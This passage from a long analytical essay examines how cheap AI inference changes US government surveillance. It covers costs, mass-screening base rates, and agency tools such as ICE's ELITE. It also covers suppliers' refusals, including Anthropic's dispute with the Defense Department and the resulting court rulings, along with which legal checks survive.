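Running a million profiles through the model at $1 to $4 each would cost $1 million to $4 million. If investigators needed three hours per profile at $50 an hour, the same job would cost $150 million, 38 to 150 times as much. That is well above the tenfold difference at which Bankston and Soltani would treat a new technique as a search.

The cost will probably keep falling. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracked the lowest price of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games, and found that it fell 13-fold a year. In January 2025, for instance, scoring 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science cost about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, a newer model could do it for $0.0004. The price falls 75-fold a year when a model first reaches a given score, but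 the decline slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later.

The table applies the average and the slowest rates of decline to the cost of a million profiles. This assumes that the cost of identifying people falls as quickly as the cost of reaching a fixed test score.

| Yearly fall in price | First year | One year later | Two years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13-fold | $1 million to $4 million | $77,000 to $308,000 | $5,900 to $23,700 |
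| 4.7-fold | $1 million to $4 million | $213,000 to $851,000 | $45,000 to $181,000 |

That assumption may be too generous. A science question comes with all the information needed to answer it, but a model trying to name someone has to search the web, and the price of web searches may not fall at the same rate. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates of the general yearly decline that range from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold, depending on the task and the level of performance. Nils H. Lehr, commenting on Roodman and Bye's article, pointed out that investors cover AI companies' losses, so part of the fall in prices may be a subsidy.

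The exact rate hardly matters to a national government. Running a million profiles would cost four million dollars, the price of about 43 average American wiretaps, so the United States could already afford it. Further price cuts matter more to a small police department, a private company or a stalker.

The same prices would make an ordinary wiretap much cheaper to review. At $50 an hour, paying someone to read the 2,084,741 text messages from the Louisiana tap would have cost about $290,000. If sorting a message cost as much as answering one of those science questions, a model could sort them all for $834. It might misunderstand slang or code words, but investigators could afford to have it read everything several times.

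### Screening a whole country

Cheap inference lets an agency examine everyone in the hope of finding a few dangerous people. Suppose an agency screens 260 million adults for 2,600 targets, or one person in 100,000. Suppose also that its software detects 99 percent of the targets and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 2,600 targets | 2,574 | 26 |
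| 259,997,400 other people | 2,599,974 | 257,397,426 |

The software finds nearly all the targets, but it also flags about 2.6 million innocent people, so only about one flag in 1,000 is correct. For even half of the flags to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from one in 100 to about one in 100,000. These figures are also optimistic for a search for terrorists, because there are too few known cases to establish that any software detects 99 percent of them.

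Whether mass screening can work depends on what the agency does with the list, though critics often conclude from calculations like this that it cannot. If a full investigation takes one investigator a week, investigating everyone flagged would occupy 52,000 people for a year, nearly four times the FBI's 13,785 agents. If an analyst can dismiss most cases after an hour, 1,300 people could finish in a year, which a large government could manage.

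An agency could also use a second AI system to check the first. If it were just as accurate and made unrelated mistakes, it would cut the number of innocent people on the list to about 26,000 and keep 2,548 of the targets. In practice, both systems would probably use the same posts and travel records and misclassify some of the same people.

False alarms limit an agency much less when it doesn't need to prove anything. The authorities in Xinjiang sent most of the people on one week's list to camps. An official who can refuse a visa or order a traffic stop on suspicion alone also loses little when the software is wrong, because most of the harm falls on the person it flagged.

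The base-rate problem disappears when an agency already knows whom it wants, because it doesn't have to pick a handful of targets out of the whole population. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that ICE sends as many as 50,000 names per company each month to private contractors, who use databases and AI to help find where those people live. A wrong address can still send officers to a stranger's home.

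### Suspicious journeys

The Border Patrol runs one of the few American programs known to search for suspicious behaviour among millions of ordinary people. *Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining those with ‘suspicious’ travel patterns* (Tau and Burke, 2025), an Associated Press investigation, describes a network of license plate readers, some hidden in traffic barrels, that reaches from the Mexican border to Detroit. An algorithm looks for unusual journeys, based on a car's origin, destination and route, and sends them to a person for inspection. The reporters could not find out exactly what counts as unusual.

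If the journey still looks suspicious, agents may ask local police to stop the car. The officer then finds another reason for the stop, such as speeding or an air freshener hanging in the windscreen, and does not mention the tip. A former official compared the program to a more sophisticated version of the hunches agents used to develop on patrol, although an agent on patrol could watch only one road at a time.

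In 2022 Alek Schott drove from Houston to a town near the border for a business meeting, stayed overnight and drove home. Sheriff's deputies stopped him at the Border Patrol's request, held him by the road for more than an hour, searched his car and found nothing. One deputy said that "nine times out of 10, this is what happens". In February 2025, police in Texas stopped Lorenzo Gutierrez Lugo, who was delivering parcels to Mexico for a small trucking company. They found no contraband but arrested him because he was carrying thousands of dollars in cash, which his supervisor said had come from customers. Prosecutors never charged him, and his employer estimates it spent $20,000 on legal fees.

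Nobody outside the government knows how often the program works. A former agent told the AP that 85 percent of the stops based on patterns he had learned to recognize turned up contraband. A former official from another region could not recall any successful seizure based on travel patterns alone. Even if nine searches in ten find nothing, the program is far more accurate than the imaginary national screening, probably because smugglers are much more common on those roads than terrorists are in the general population. A fruitless stop also takes the police only about an hour, so they have little reason to ignore a weak flag. Senator Markey's office (2025) questioned the program in a letter four days after the article appeared.

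### Visas, tips and addresses

Officials who review social media have a reading problem much like the one the CIA had with opened mail. In March 2025 Axios reported that the State Department planned to use AI to help review the accounts of tens of thousands of foreign students so that it could revoke the visas of apparent Hamas supporters. This is hard for a model because a post that condemns a war, quotes a slogan or reports the news can look like support for an armed group.

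Customs and Border Protection, the Border Patrol's parent agency, uses a commercial tool to search social media. *DHS AI Surveillance Arsenal Grows as Agency Defies Courts* (Hendrix, 2026) quotes the government's description of the tool, which translates text and recognizes objects and images so analysts can review possible matches in one place instead of running several searches by hand. They use it to find accounts, phone numbers and email addresses that the agency did not know about, and then check government files for unfavourable information on the person. The agency says it does not make decisions on the tool's output alone.

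ICE's Palantir system, ELITE, uses a language model for a simpler task. DHS's *Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting* explains that the model extracts addresses from documents such as arrest histories and warrants, which officers previously had to read themselves. Officers review the results and decide which leads to follow. The news site 404 Media, which obtained the user guide, reported that ELITE also scores the reliability of each address and shows potential targets on a map. Officers can therefore choose a neighbourhood by the number of people they might arrest there.

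White House rules require extra safeguards for AI uses with serious consequences, including an assessment of their likely impact. An agency can exempt a system if its output is not "a principal basis" for a decision that significantly affects people. The department exempted ELITE because it only supplies addresses for officers to check. That is a reasonable description of a single arrest, but it leaves out the effect on the number of arrests, since officers can visit many more homes if they no longer have to search the paperwork for each address.

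Officers also use Mobile Fortify, an app that compares a face or fingerprints with government records. Hendrix cites a report that the app misidentified the same woman twice during an immigration raid, although ICE had called its results "definitive". FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) found that ICE had been using the app since May 2025 without completing an impact assessment or giving people a way to appeal its results.

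### What the inventories leave out

Much of this information is public because federal agencies must publish lists of their AI systems. In January 2026 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) listed 238 uses and the Justice Department listed 315. Brookings counts 86 of the DHS uses and 170 of the Justice Department uses as law enforcement. The FBI's total rose from 19 in 2024 to 50 in 2025, and in August 2026 an FBI official said the bureau had approved 139, according to FedScoop (2026).

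These totals show that the agencies are adopting AI quickly, but they don't measure how many people the agencies watch with it. A tool that transcribes a single interview and one that tracks vehicles across the country each count as one use. The inventories also exclude classified and sensitive systems, so they contain almost nothing about the NSA or the CIA.

Even the published entries have large gaps. Hendrix found that more than 80 percent of the risk-management fields in Homeland Security's entries were empty. The FBI had not finished the required assessments for its high-impact systems, FEDagent reported. The information can also arrive late. ICE used an AI translation tool in immigration interviews for a year before the inventory showed it was in use, according to FedScoop.

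### What still limits inference

A model can draw conclusions only from data an agency can obtain. Agencies can buy a lot of data from brokers, but the records they already hold are often scattered among incompatible systems. The Council on Foreign Relations points out that the FBI and the Drug Enforcement Administration use different license plate systems, and that an FBI analyst might need seven AI tools to examine the evidence in one case. These divisions are inefficient, but they give people some of the protection that separate paper files once did. Websites can add to that protection by making users' posts harder to download in bulk, as Lermen and colleagues recommend. They doubt that AI companies can reliably block attempts to identify people, because each step, such as summarizing a profile, looks harmless by itself.

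Acting on a conclusion still takes people. A contractor may return thousands of addresses in a month, but ICE has to send officers to each one and find space to detain anyone they arrest. In the cost model, when the cost of inference (*i*) falls almost to zero, the costs of collection (*c*) and action (*a*) remain. Agencies then have a reason to choose actions that need few staff, such as cancelling a visa or adding a name to a watch list.

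Models also remain weaker at analysis than one would expect from their test scores. The research group Epoch AI gave six of them work from its own staff's jobs. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. The models tended to settle for their first attempt and had trouble picking out the most important findings. An intelligence analyst with the same weaknesses could summarize every message in a case and still overlook the most important one.

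This limit may not last. In October, the leading models scored 65 percent on average in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026). In the November results, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent, though OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra still scored 65. Many surveillance jobs also don't require an employee's judgment. ICE's model only has to find an address in a warrant, and the Border Patrol's algorithm only has to give a deputy a reason to look for a broken tail light.

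## Suppliers that refuse the government, 2001 to 2026

Private companies supply much of the AI and much of the data that American agencies use for surveillance. Telephone companies run the networks, phone makers write the software that locks a phone, and a few AI developers train the most capable models. A government that wants something these companies control has to buy it, order the company to provide it, or get it without the company's knowledge.

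A refusal works best when nobody else has what the agency wants, as when Google stopped storing its users' Location History. If a rival sells much the same thing, the agency only has to go through the trouble of switching and accept any loss in quality.

### Qwest and the companies that cooperated

In the autumn of 2001, the NSA asked Qwest, which ran local telephone service in 14 mostly western states, for its customers' calling records. Qwest's chief executive, Joseph Nacchio, asked whether the agency had a warrant or other legal order. According to his lawyer, Nacchio learned that it had none and did not want to seek one, so he refused.

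Qwest could only partly protect its customers, because a call between customers of different companies can leave a record at both. If a company has 10 percent of a country's customers and everyone calls at random, 90 percent of its customers' calls go to people at other companies. Most people call others nearby, so the share was probably lower for Qwest's customers. Nacchio later claimed that the NSA had withheld lucrative contracts because he turned down an earlier request, in February 2001. He never proved this claim, which he made while fighting insider-trading charges that led to his conviction by a jury in 2007.

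The companies that cooperated faced about 40 lawsuits after the press revealed the program. Congress gave them immunity in July 2008, in the same law that created Section 702. A court had to dismiss a case if the Attorney General certified that the company had received written assurance that the program was lawful and authorized by the President. The court did not have to decide whether the program was actually lawful. A federal judge dismissed the main group of cases in 2009, and an appeals court upheld the immunity in 2011.

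In 1947 the Defense Secretary could not promise the cable companies that his successors would not prosecute them. Congress gave the telephone companies lasting protection after they had cooperated. Companies that receive a secret request in future may expect the same protection, which weakens one of their main reasons to refuse.

Courts can force some companies to comply. In 2007, Yahoo refused to hand over foreigners' messages that the government had demanded under a temporary law that preceded Section 702. The secret foreign intelligence court ruled against Yahoo, which complied in 2008 after the government threatened to fine it $250,000 a day.

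### Encryption and the San Bernardino iPhone

After the Snowden leak, several companies changed their products so that they could no longer give governments some of their customers' data. In September 2014 Apple released software for phones that the company itself could not unlock. By April 2016 WhatsApp had given its billion users *end-to-end encryption*, which lets only the sender and the recipient read a message. James Clapper, then Director of National Intelligence, said the leak had sped up the spread of commercial encryption by about seven years. A company that cannot read its customers' messages doesn't have to decide whether to obey each new order to hand them over. But end-to-end encryption usually leaves the metadata exposed, and governments can press companies to weaken it. Apple withdrew its strongest cloud encryption from new British users in February 2025, after the government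 reportedly ordered it to provide access.

After a married couple killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, in December 2015, the FBI had the husband's work iPhone but not its passcode, and the phone might erase its data after ten wrong guesses. In February 2016 a judge ordered Apple to write software that would turn off this protection. The order relied on the All Writs Act of 1789, which lets courts issue orders needed to carry out their other powers. Apple had already supplied older backups of the phone, but it refused to write the software. It argued that the government could not force a company to create a tool for breaking its own security, and that other investigators would soon demand the same.

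On 21 March, the day before the hearing, the government said that an outside party had shown the FBI another way into the phone. A week later it had opened the phone and dropped the case, so no appeals court decided whether Apple had to comply. The Justice Department's inspector general later found that one FBI unit already knew of an outside company close to a solution, but that officials asked the unit for help only shortly before they went to court.

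The FBI reportedly paid about $900,000 to get into the phone. Few investigations could justify that expense, so Apple's refusal still protected most owners of locked phones for a time. By 2018, a company called Grayshift was selling police a device that could unlock many iPhones, at $15,000 for 300 uses, or $50 each. Apple then changed its software to block such devices, and it has been competing with their makers ever since.

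### Microsoft and the Israeli army's recordings

Microsoft refused an existing customer. On 6 August 2025 the *Guardian*, working with two Israeli publications, reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit, Unit 8200, was storing recordings of the phone calls of Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank on Microsoft's cloud computers in Europe. The collection reportedly reached as much as 8,000 terabytes, enough to hold a year of calls by 2.4 million people at Villasenor's estimate of 3.3 gigabytes per person per year.

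Microsoft opened an inquiry, and on 25 September its president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had cut off some of the unit's cloud storage and AI services. Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. But the *Guardian* reported that the unit had moved the recordings out of the Dutch data center within days of the first article and planned to transfer them to Amazon's cloud. Microsoft also kept its other contracts with the Israeli military. Because the company promises not to read customers' data, its staff had not looked at the stored recordings and relied on press reports to learn what the unit was doing.

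### Anthropic's two limits

American defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, since 2024. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, could use Claude to analyze foreign intelligence and for offensive cyber operations. The terms prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without a person's decision.

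These limits on the department existed only in the contract, so they depended on officials keeping to them. Anthropic could not see what officials typed into Claude, and could not change the model or shut it down once the department had installed it. The department accepted the limits when it awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025.

That autumn it asked Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services.

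Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave him three days to accept. Otherwise, Hegseth said, he would designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label for suppliers that might sabotage government systems. He also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a law for obtaining essential supplies, to make Anthropic provide Claude without the limits. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Anthropic is a likely saboteur and the second implies that it is essential to national security.

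Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with the company, even work unrelated to defense. He signed the formal decision on 3 March. On the morning of 4 March the department's negotiator, Emil Michael, sent Amodei new contract wording and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

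### Why "lawful" was the crux

The department said that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans and that such surveillance was illegal. If that were true, Anthropic's limit would not have stopped the department from doing anything it wanted to do. But agencies can lawfully buy location records, browsing histories and identity data without a warrant. An official could give all of it to a language model and ask for a profile of everyone who attended a protest. No American statute clearly forbids this. Amodei told Michael that AI had changed surveillance "in ways that existing law was not written to address".

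Amodei wrote in a leaked memo to staff that, near the end of the negotiations, the department offered to accept Anthropic's terms if the company deleted a phrase about the "analysis of bulk acquired data". This is one side's account, written in anger, but it suggests that the remaining disagreement was about surveillance that is legal.

"Lawful" also depends on who interprets the law. From 2006 to 2015, bulk collection of telephone records would have satisfied an "any lawful use" clause, because government lawyers had secretly interpreted the law to allow it and a secret court had approved it.

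### Who should decide

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". In the government's view, Congress and the courts decide what is legal, elected officials and their appointees choose among the legal options, and a company that sells to the military has no further say. Michael complained that Anthropic had offered to consider exceptions to its limits if officials called for permission when they needed one, which could be dangerous in the middle of an operation. He also said that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in an operation abroad, although Amodei told the department that Anthropic had no objection.

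This argument is strong for military operations. Voters can remove a president but not Amodei, and another company might refuse for much worse reasons, such as loyalty to a party or a foreign customer. If every capable developer imposed the same limit, it would work like a law nobody had voted for.

The argument is weaker for domestic surveillance, because voters cannot judge programs they don't know about. Congress has never expressly approved the bulk purchase of Americans' data, and the House has voted to ban much of it. One company's refusal is also much weaker than a veto, because officials can still buy from other companies.

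### What the rivals signed

OpenAI announced an agreement with the department within hours of Anthropic's exclusion and published parts of the contract the next day. The department may use OpenAI's models "for all lawful purposes". The contract bars "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information", but only in line with a list of existing laws and orders, so the ban adds little to them.

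After heavy criticism, OpenAI announced stronger contract wording on 2 March. Under the new wording, consistent with applicable law, its system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". The department agreed that this rules out deliberate tracking with "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". OpenAI said that intelligence agencies within the department, such as the NSA, could not use its services without a further change to the contract.

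The revised clause covers purchased data, which was Anthropic's main worry. Its weak points are the words "intentionally" and "deliberately". An analyst who collects thousands of Americans' details while studying a foreign group could say that the surveillance of Americans was not intentional or deliberate. Amodei's memo had dismissed the safeguards in OpenAI's original deal as "safety theater". Still, the department accepted a limit on purchased data from OpenAI days after punishing Anthropic, which had insisted on limits of its own. Either the dispute with Anthropic was about more than that limit, or the department thought that OpenAI's wording left the final judgment with the department's own lawyers.

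Other companies appear to have asked for less. Elon Musk's xAI reportedly accepted the lawful-use standard for classified work in February. Google reportedly did the same in April, while stating that its system was not intended for domestic mass surveillance and acknowledging that it had no veto over lawful government decisions. Neither company published its contract.

### Two laws and two rulings

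Hegseth had used two different laws against Anthropic, so the company had to sue in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended one designation and the wider bans on 26 March 2026. In Washington, the D.C. Circuit appeals court refused on 8 April to suspend the other. MeriTalk reported that Anthropic therefore could not take defense contracts but could keep working with other agencies. The two courts also reached opposite results in their final rulings.

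| | California | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A defense procurement law dating from 2010 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Whose conduct counts | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| The feared conduct | Sabotaging or otherwise "subverting" a system | Sabotaging or otherwise "manipulating" a product |
| Why the department acted, according to the court | Mainly Anthropic's public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |
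| Result | Designation unlawful, 27 August | Designation upheld 2–1, 25 September |

Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and had denied it a fair chance to respond before acting. She noted that the contract limits on Claude had been in force for two years and no one in the department had called them a security risk. In his memo justifying the designation, Michael wrote that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

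Lin's ruling protects a company that criticizes the government, but it does not make the company's limits binding on anyone. She did not decide whether analysing purchased data in bulk is legal, and she wrote that the department was "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice". MeriTalk notes that the department may still end its relationship with Anthropic by lawful means.

The appeals court interpreted the same events differently in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The D.C. Circuit majority agreed that Anthropic's advocacy was protected speech but found that it had not caused the exclusion. According to an extract in Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), Anthropic had argued for limits on AI since its founding, and the department had kept giving it work until the negotiations failed. The timing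 cannot show whether the refusal or the criticism led to the exclusion, because Amodei refused the contract term and criticized it publicly in the same statement.

The judges also read the 2018 law broadly. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a trade group that supported Anthropic in court, explains that the majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully controlling something, whatever the motive. By that definition, a company that trains its model to refuse certain tasks is a risk even if it does so openly. Anthropic had said that it had no hidden switch for turning Claude off. The majority replied that the company shapes each new version and that the department could not rely on systems "trapped in amber", quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading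 of the older, narrower law.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the 2018 law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). She also warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would face the same threat if it refused a demand. The ruling's most important consequence for surveillance is that the majority's reading makes limits trained into a model grounds for excluding its supplier. Such limits can work without anyone watching, whereas limits written into a contract are nearly impossible to enforce on a classified network.

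On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the Defense Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Seventeen former officials from both parties supported the request, as Vincent (2026) reports in *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider*. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that it would agree, because it had reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018. The government's appeal against Lin's March order had been on hold until the Washington court ruled.

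### How long the refusal delayed the department

The department moved to other suppliers without waiting for the courts. By June, Michael said, it had completed about two-thirds of the move, with OpenAI's and Google's models going onto classified networks. In September it expected to have moved all its classified AI work away from Anthropic by October, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). Anthropic's refusal thus denied the department a supplier it already used, and replacing Anthropic took about seven months.

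A company has more bargaining power when its product is clearly better than its rivals'. In April, while the government was defending the designation in court, officials were discussing how to work with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos. News reports cited by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California said the NSA, part of the Defense Department, had begun using Mythos.

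## Which checks survive cheap inference

Anthropic's refusal delayed the Defense Department by about seven months. Some older checks on surveillance lasted for decades, while others disappeared once a machine could do the work. How well a check holds up against AI depends on why it worked. A requirement for a judge's signature still has force when software can read everything, but it may apply to the wrong step.

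### Expense and separate files

The expense of surveillance protected even people who had no idea that anyone might want to watch them. AI weakens this check more than any other, because a government can now try to identify a million anonymous writers for the price of a few dozen wiretaps. Only the cost of acting on the results remains, and nothing automatically replaces the lost protection. Legislatures would have to decide how many people the government may analyze, a number that budgets used to limit.

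Keeping records separate also protected people partly because combining them took labour. Someone had to reconcile files that used different formats and spellings, and language models are good at this. The separation has held up better where a specific statute required it. In 2025 the laws on tax and food aid records gave judges grounds to stop particular transfers, while the broader Privacy Act helped much less. A law that names the data, the recipient and the permitted purpose can therefore replace some of the protection that incompatible files used to give.

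### Permission to search

A judge still has to sign a wiretap order, however cheap it becomes to review the calls. But judges know only what the police tell them. *Fourth Amendment Anti-Theory* (Tokson 2026) recounts the arrest of Randal Reid, whom police in Georgia jailed for six days over purses stolen in Louisiana, a state he had never visited. Facial recognition software had misidentified him. The Louisiana detective did not mention the software in the warrant application and wrote that "a credible source" had identified Reid, and a judge signed the warrant.

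Cheap inference can also weaken the probable cause requirement as a check on police. In *The Authoritarian Risks of AI Surveillance*, Tokson points out that pervasive cameras could supply probable cause against almost everyone in an area for offences like speeding or jaywalking, which would let police arrest and search nearly anyone they chose. Probable cause used to restrain officers partly because they had to notice an offence before they could act on it.

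Limits on queries are designed for searches in which a person types in a name. The rules for Section 702 require an FBI agent to give a reason before searching for an American, but a model that reads every message and reports anyone who seems dangerous doesn't start with a name. To cover it, the law would have to treat the model's report as a query. The surveillance court may already be regulating such tools. CyberScoop reported that the Justice Department was appealing the court's secret ruling of 17 March 2026 because the ruling blocked certain tools for analyzing communications. Outsiders do not know whether those tools use AI.

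### Overseers, suppliers and bans

Oversight bodies need members, access to secrets and someone in power who will act on their findings. AI takes away none of these, but it gives overseers far more to inspect. Their current problems are mostly political. For example, President Trump left the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board without a quorum in 2025. Individual members of Congress can still bargain for information. Nextgov's *House passes 45-day FISA extension after senators secure declassification deal* (2026) describes how Senator Wyden negotiated a deal to release the March ruling within 15 days as Congress extended Section 702. The administration let the deadline pass. Even when figures are published, they may not settle disputes. Congress made 56 changes to Section 702 in 2024, and two years later supporters and critics disagreed about how to interpret the numbers, according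 to CyberScoop (2026).

An agency can usually get around one supplier's refusal, because several companies sell capable language models and it can also run a downloadable model on its own computers. Refusing to keep data is a stronger check, because a better model cannot recover records that a company no longer holds.

Bans also survive cheap inference, but their wording matters more. A city that prohibits facial recognition may still let police search its video by clothing or belongings. A ban on identifying strangers in recorded video without a court order would cover both methods.

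| Check | What it depended on | What AI changes | What could replace or repair it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expense | The wages of people who read and listened | Removes most of it, except the cost of acting | Legal caps on how many people an agency may analyze |
| Prior authorization | A judge's approval and honest applications | Leaves approval in place but makes grounds for suspicion easier to produce | Approval for analysis as well as collection, and disclosure of the software used |
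| Query limits | A person entering a search term | Lets software search without one | A definition of "query" that includes automated reports |
| Separated records | Incompatible files and specific statutes | Overcomes incompatibility but not the statutes | More laws that name the data, recipient and purpose |
| Oversight bodies | Members, access and political support | Increases the amount to inspect | Automated audits and protection against dismissal |
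| Leaks | Employees who knew and objected | Reduces the number who know | Protected channels for engineers, and records that officials cannot alter |
| Supplier refusal | A lack of good substitutes | Weakens it where rival models are similar | Statutory limits that bind every supplier |
| Bans | Clear wording and enforcement | Offers ways around bans on one technology | Bans on a result, whatever the method |

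### Are checks arriving faster?

Five of the best-known checks suggest that the law has become much quicker.

| Practice | Start of the count | Limit | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| British interception | 1844, scandal over Mazzini's letters | 1985, first full statute | 141 |
| American wiretaps | 1928, *Olmstead* | 1967, *Katz* | 39 |
| Intelligence files on Americans | 1945, start of SHAMROCK | 1978, Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act | 33 |
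| Bulk telephone records | 2001, the President's program | 2015, USA FREEDOM Act | 14 |
| Geofence searches | 2019, the Midlothian robbery | 2026, *Chatrie* | 7 |

These delays are counted from different kinds of starting points. The public already knew about letter-opening in 1844 and wiretapping in 1928, whereas the counts for 1945 and 2001 begin with secret programs. Most of the delay in those two cases passed before the public found out. Congress passed its 1978 law within four years of Seymour Hersh's article, and its 2015 law within two years of the Snowden leak. The geofence count starts with a single robbery, but the delay would be ten years if it started with Google's first geofence warrant in 2016. Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOTUS holds that cell phone user has reasonable expectation of privacy* (2026) notes that the appeals court must still decide whether the warrant in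 the robbery case was reasonable.

The choice of cases distorts the trend even more. A practice that began in 2016 can appear on a list of successful checks in 2026 only if its check took ten years or less. Slower cases from the same period are still unresolved, so they are not on the list. Section 702 is 18 years old, and Congress has never required a warrant to search its data for Americans' communications. British police first tried live facial recognition in 2016, and Parliament has not yet passed a law on it. The list also omits some fast checks from earlier decades. Congress ended the plan for a national data center within about five years, and Total Information Awareness lasted less than two.

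Some of the improvement may still be real. Since *Katz*, defendants have been able to challenge methods that involve no physical intrusion, and advocacy groups now look for such cases. But a check as quick as *Chatrie* would still take seven years. If the cost of a fixed AI task kept falling 4.7-fold a year, the slower of the two rates used earlier for identifying people, it would fall about 50,000-fold in that time.

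### Whether courts restore the balance

Kerr's theory of equilibrium adjustment gives some grounds for optimism. It holds that judges change the rules to offset new tools. The baseline is an imaginary "Year Zero", when no one had tools for committing or investigating crimes and police watched suspects in public, questioned witnesses and searched houses by hand. On this theory, courts should respond to cheap inference by tightening the rules, as the Supreme Court did for phone location records.

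Kerr considers rules that apply only for a limited time, but prefers that courts wait for a technology to settle. AI strengthens the case for temporary rules because it is changing so quickly that it may not settle for many years.

In *Data Scanning and the Fourth Amendment*, Kerr (2026) asks how large a search police conduct when software scans an enormous database. Kerr argues that the size of the search depends mainly on how police set the filter and what the results reveal to human observers, directly or by implication, and much less on how much raw data passes through the filter.

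*Data Mining, Dog Sniffs, and the Fourth Amendment* (2014) describes an algorithm that scans all the personal data available to the government and flags someone who has bought fertilizer and a large truck and has emailed a Lebanese address. An agent then goes through the person's bank records, purchases, browsing and contacts, and finds that the person is a farmer who was asking an uncle for advice. On Kerr's approach, scanning everyone else's data would probably count for little, because the agent learns almost nothing about them. Reading the farmer's records would count for much more. This approach sensibly compares what officials learn, but it fits poorly with software that acts alone, because a system could put the farmer on a watch list without any human seeing the records.

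In a review of Kerr's 2025 book, *The Digital Fourth Amendment*, Tokson calls Kerr's theory "virtually unfalsifiable". Kerr can explain a court's decision as an analogy if it applies an old rule to a new technology, and as an adjustment if it makes a new rule. He describes *Carpenter*, the 2018 ruling on phone records, as a prominent adjustment, but maintains that the ruling was wrong because the tracking was not precise enough. Kerr also argued that geofence data should have no constitutional protection, a position the Court rejected in June 2026. Tokson does think Kerr's method works well where the old and new situations are similar, as with searches of computers under a warrant.

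Their disagreement about purchased data matters most for AI. Kerr sees little reason for courts to restrict government purchases, partly because few court cases involve them. Tokson replies that agencies take great care to keep purchases out of court documents, and that some sellers forbid customers to mention them in legal proceedings. Judges cannot correct a shift in power if no one brings them a case about it, so Kerr's theory is more useful for predicting what happens once a court has a case than whether it will get one.

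### Planning for a tyrant

Tokson's broader fear is *authoritarian drift*, in which AI gradually removes the need for other people's cooperation. In December 2024 South Korea's president declared martial law and sent soldiers to take over the National Assembly. Staff and legislators barricaded the doors, and the soldiers did not fire on them. Tokson argues that automated forces would not have hesitated. A human analyst who dislikes an assignment can also resist by stalling, refusing or telling a reporter.

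Tokson wants judges to assess a surveillance system by assuming the government will use it everywhere and aggressively. Police might then be allowed to search video only after someone reports a crime, and only for the people and places involved. Lawmakers could also bar AI systems from generating their own crime reports and give civilian boards a say in how the systems are used. Tokson's argument about drift is stronger than the evidence for it. Much of that evidence comes from China, where the police answered to the Communist Party long before they had AI, and the most alarming examples require far more capable robots than police now have.

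Ferguson (2021), in *Surveillance and the Tyrant Test*, starts from a similar fear and argues that lawmakers should assume officials will abuse a new technology, and permit it only if the safeguards would restrain a tyrant. Under this test, a legislature must approve each technology before police use it. Police need published rules and a judge's permission, local institutions need real authority over the police, and individuals need the right to sue. Some things should be off limits even with a warrant, such as private papers and perhaps the data that devices collect at home.

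License plate readers photograph everyone, so police cannot show probable cause before collecting the images. Ferguson would instead require a warrant to search the database. After a bank robbery, officers would have to show that the getaway car was probably in it. Ferguson admits that these requirements would slow the police down, encourage lawsuits and produce inconsistent local decisions, and that people who want to abolish police surveillance would still find the test too weak. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group, took a compatible position before a House subcommittee in June. Its analyst Matthew Guariglia said that governments must not adopt powerful AI without strong and clear safeguards (Richman, 2026, *EFF Testifies to Congress on Protecting Americans’ Rights from Government AI*).

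Few programs in American history would have passed the tyrant test. The national data center came closest to being put to that test, because its supporters had to explain it to Congress before they could build it. A real tyrant could ignore or repeal the safeguards, and spreading them among several institutions only means the tyrant has to defeat more than one institution.

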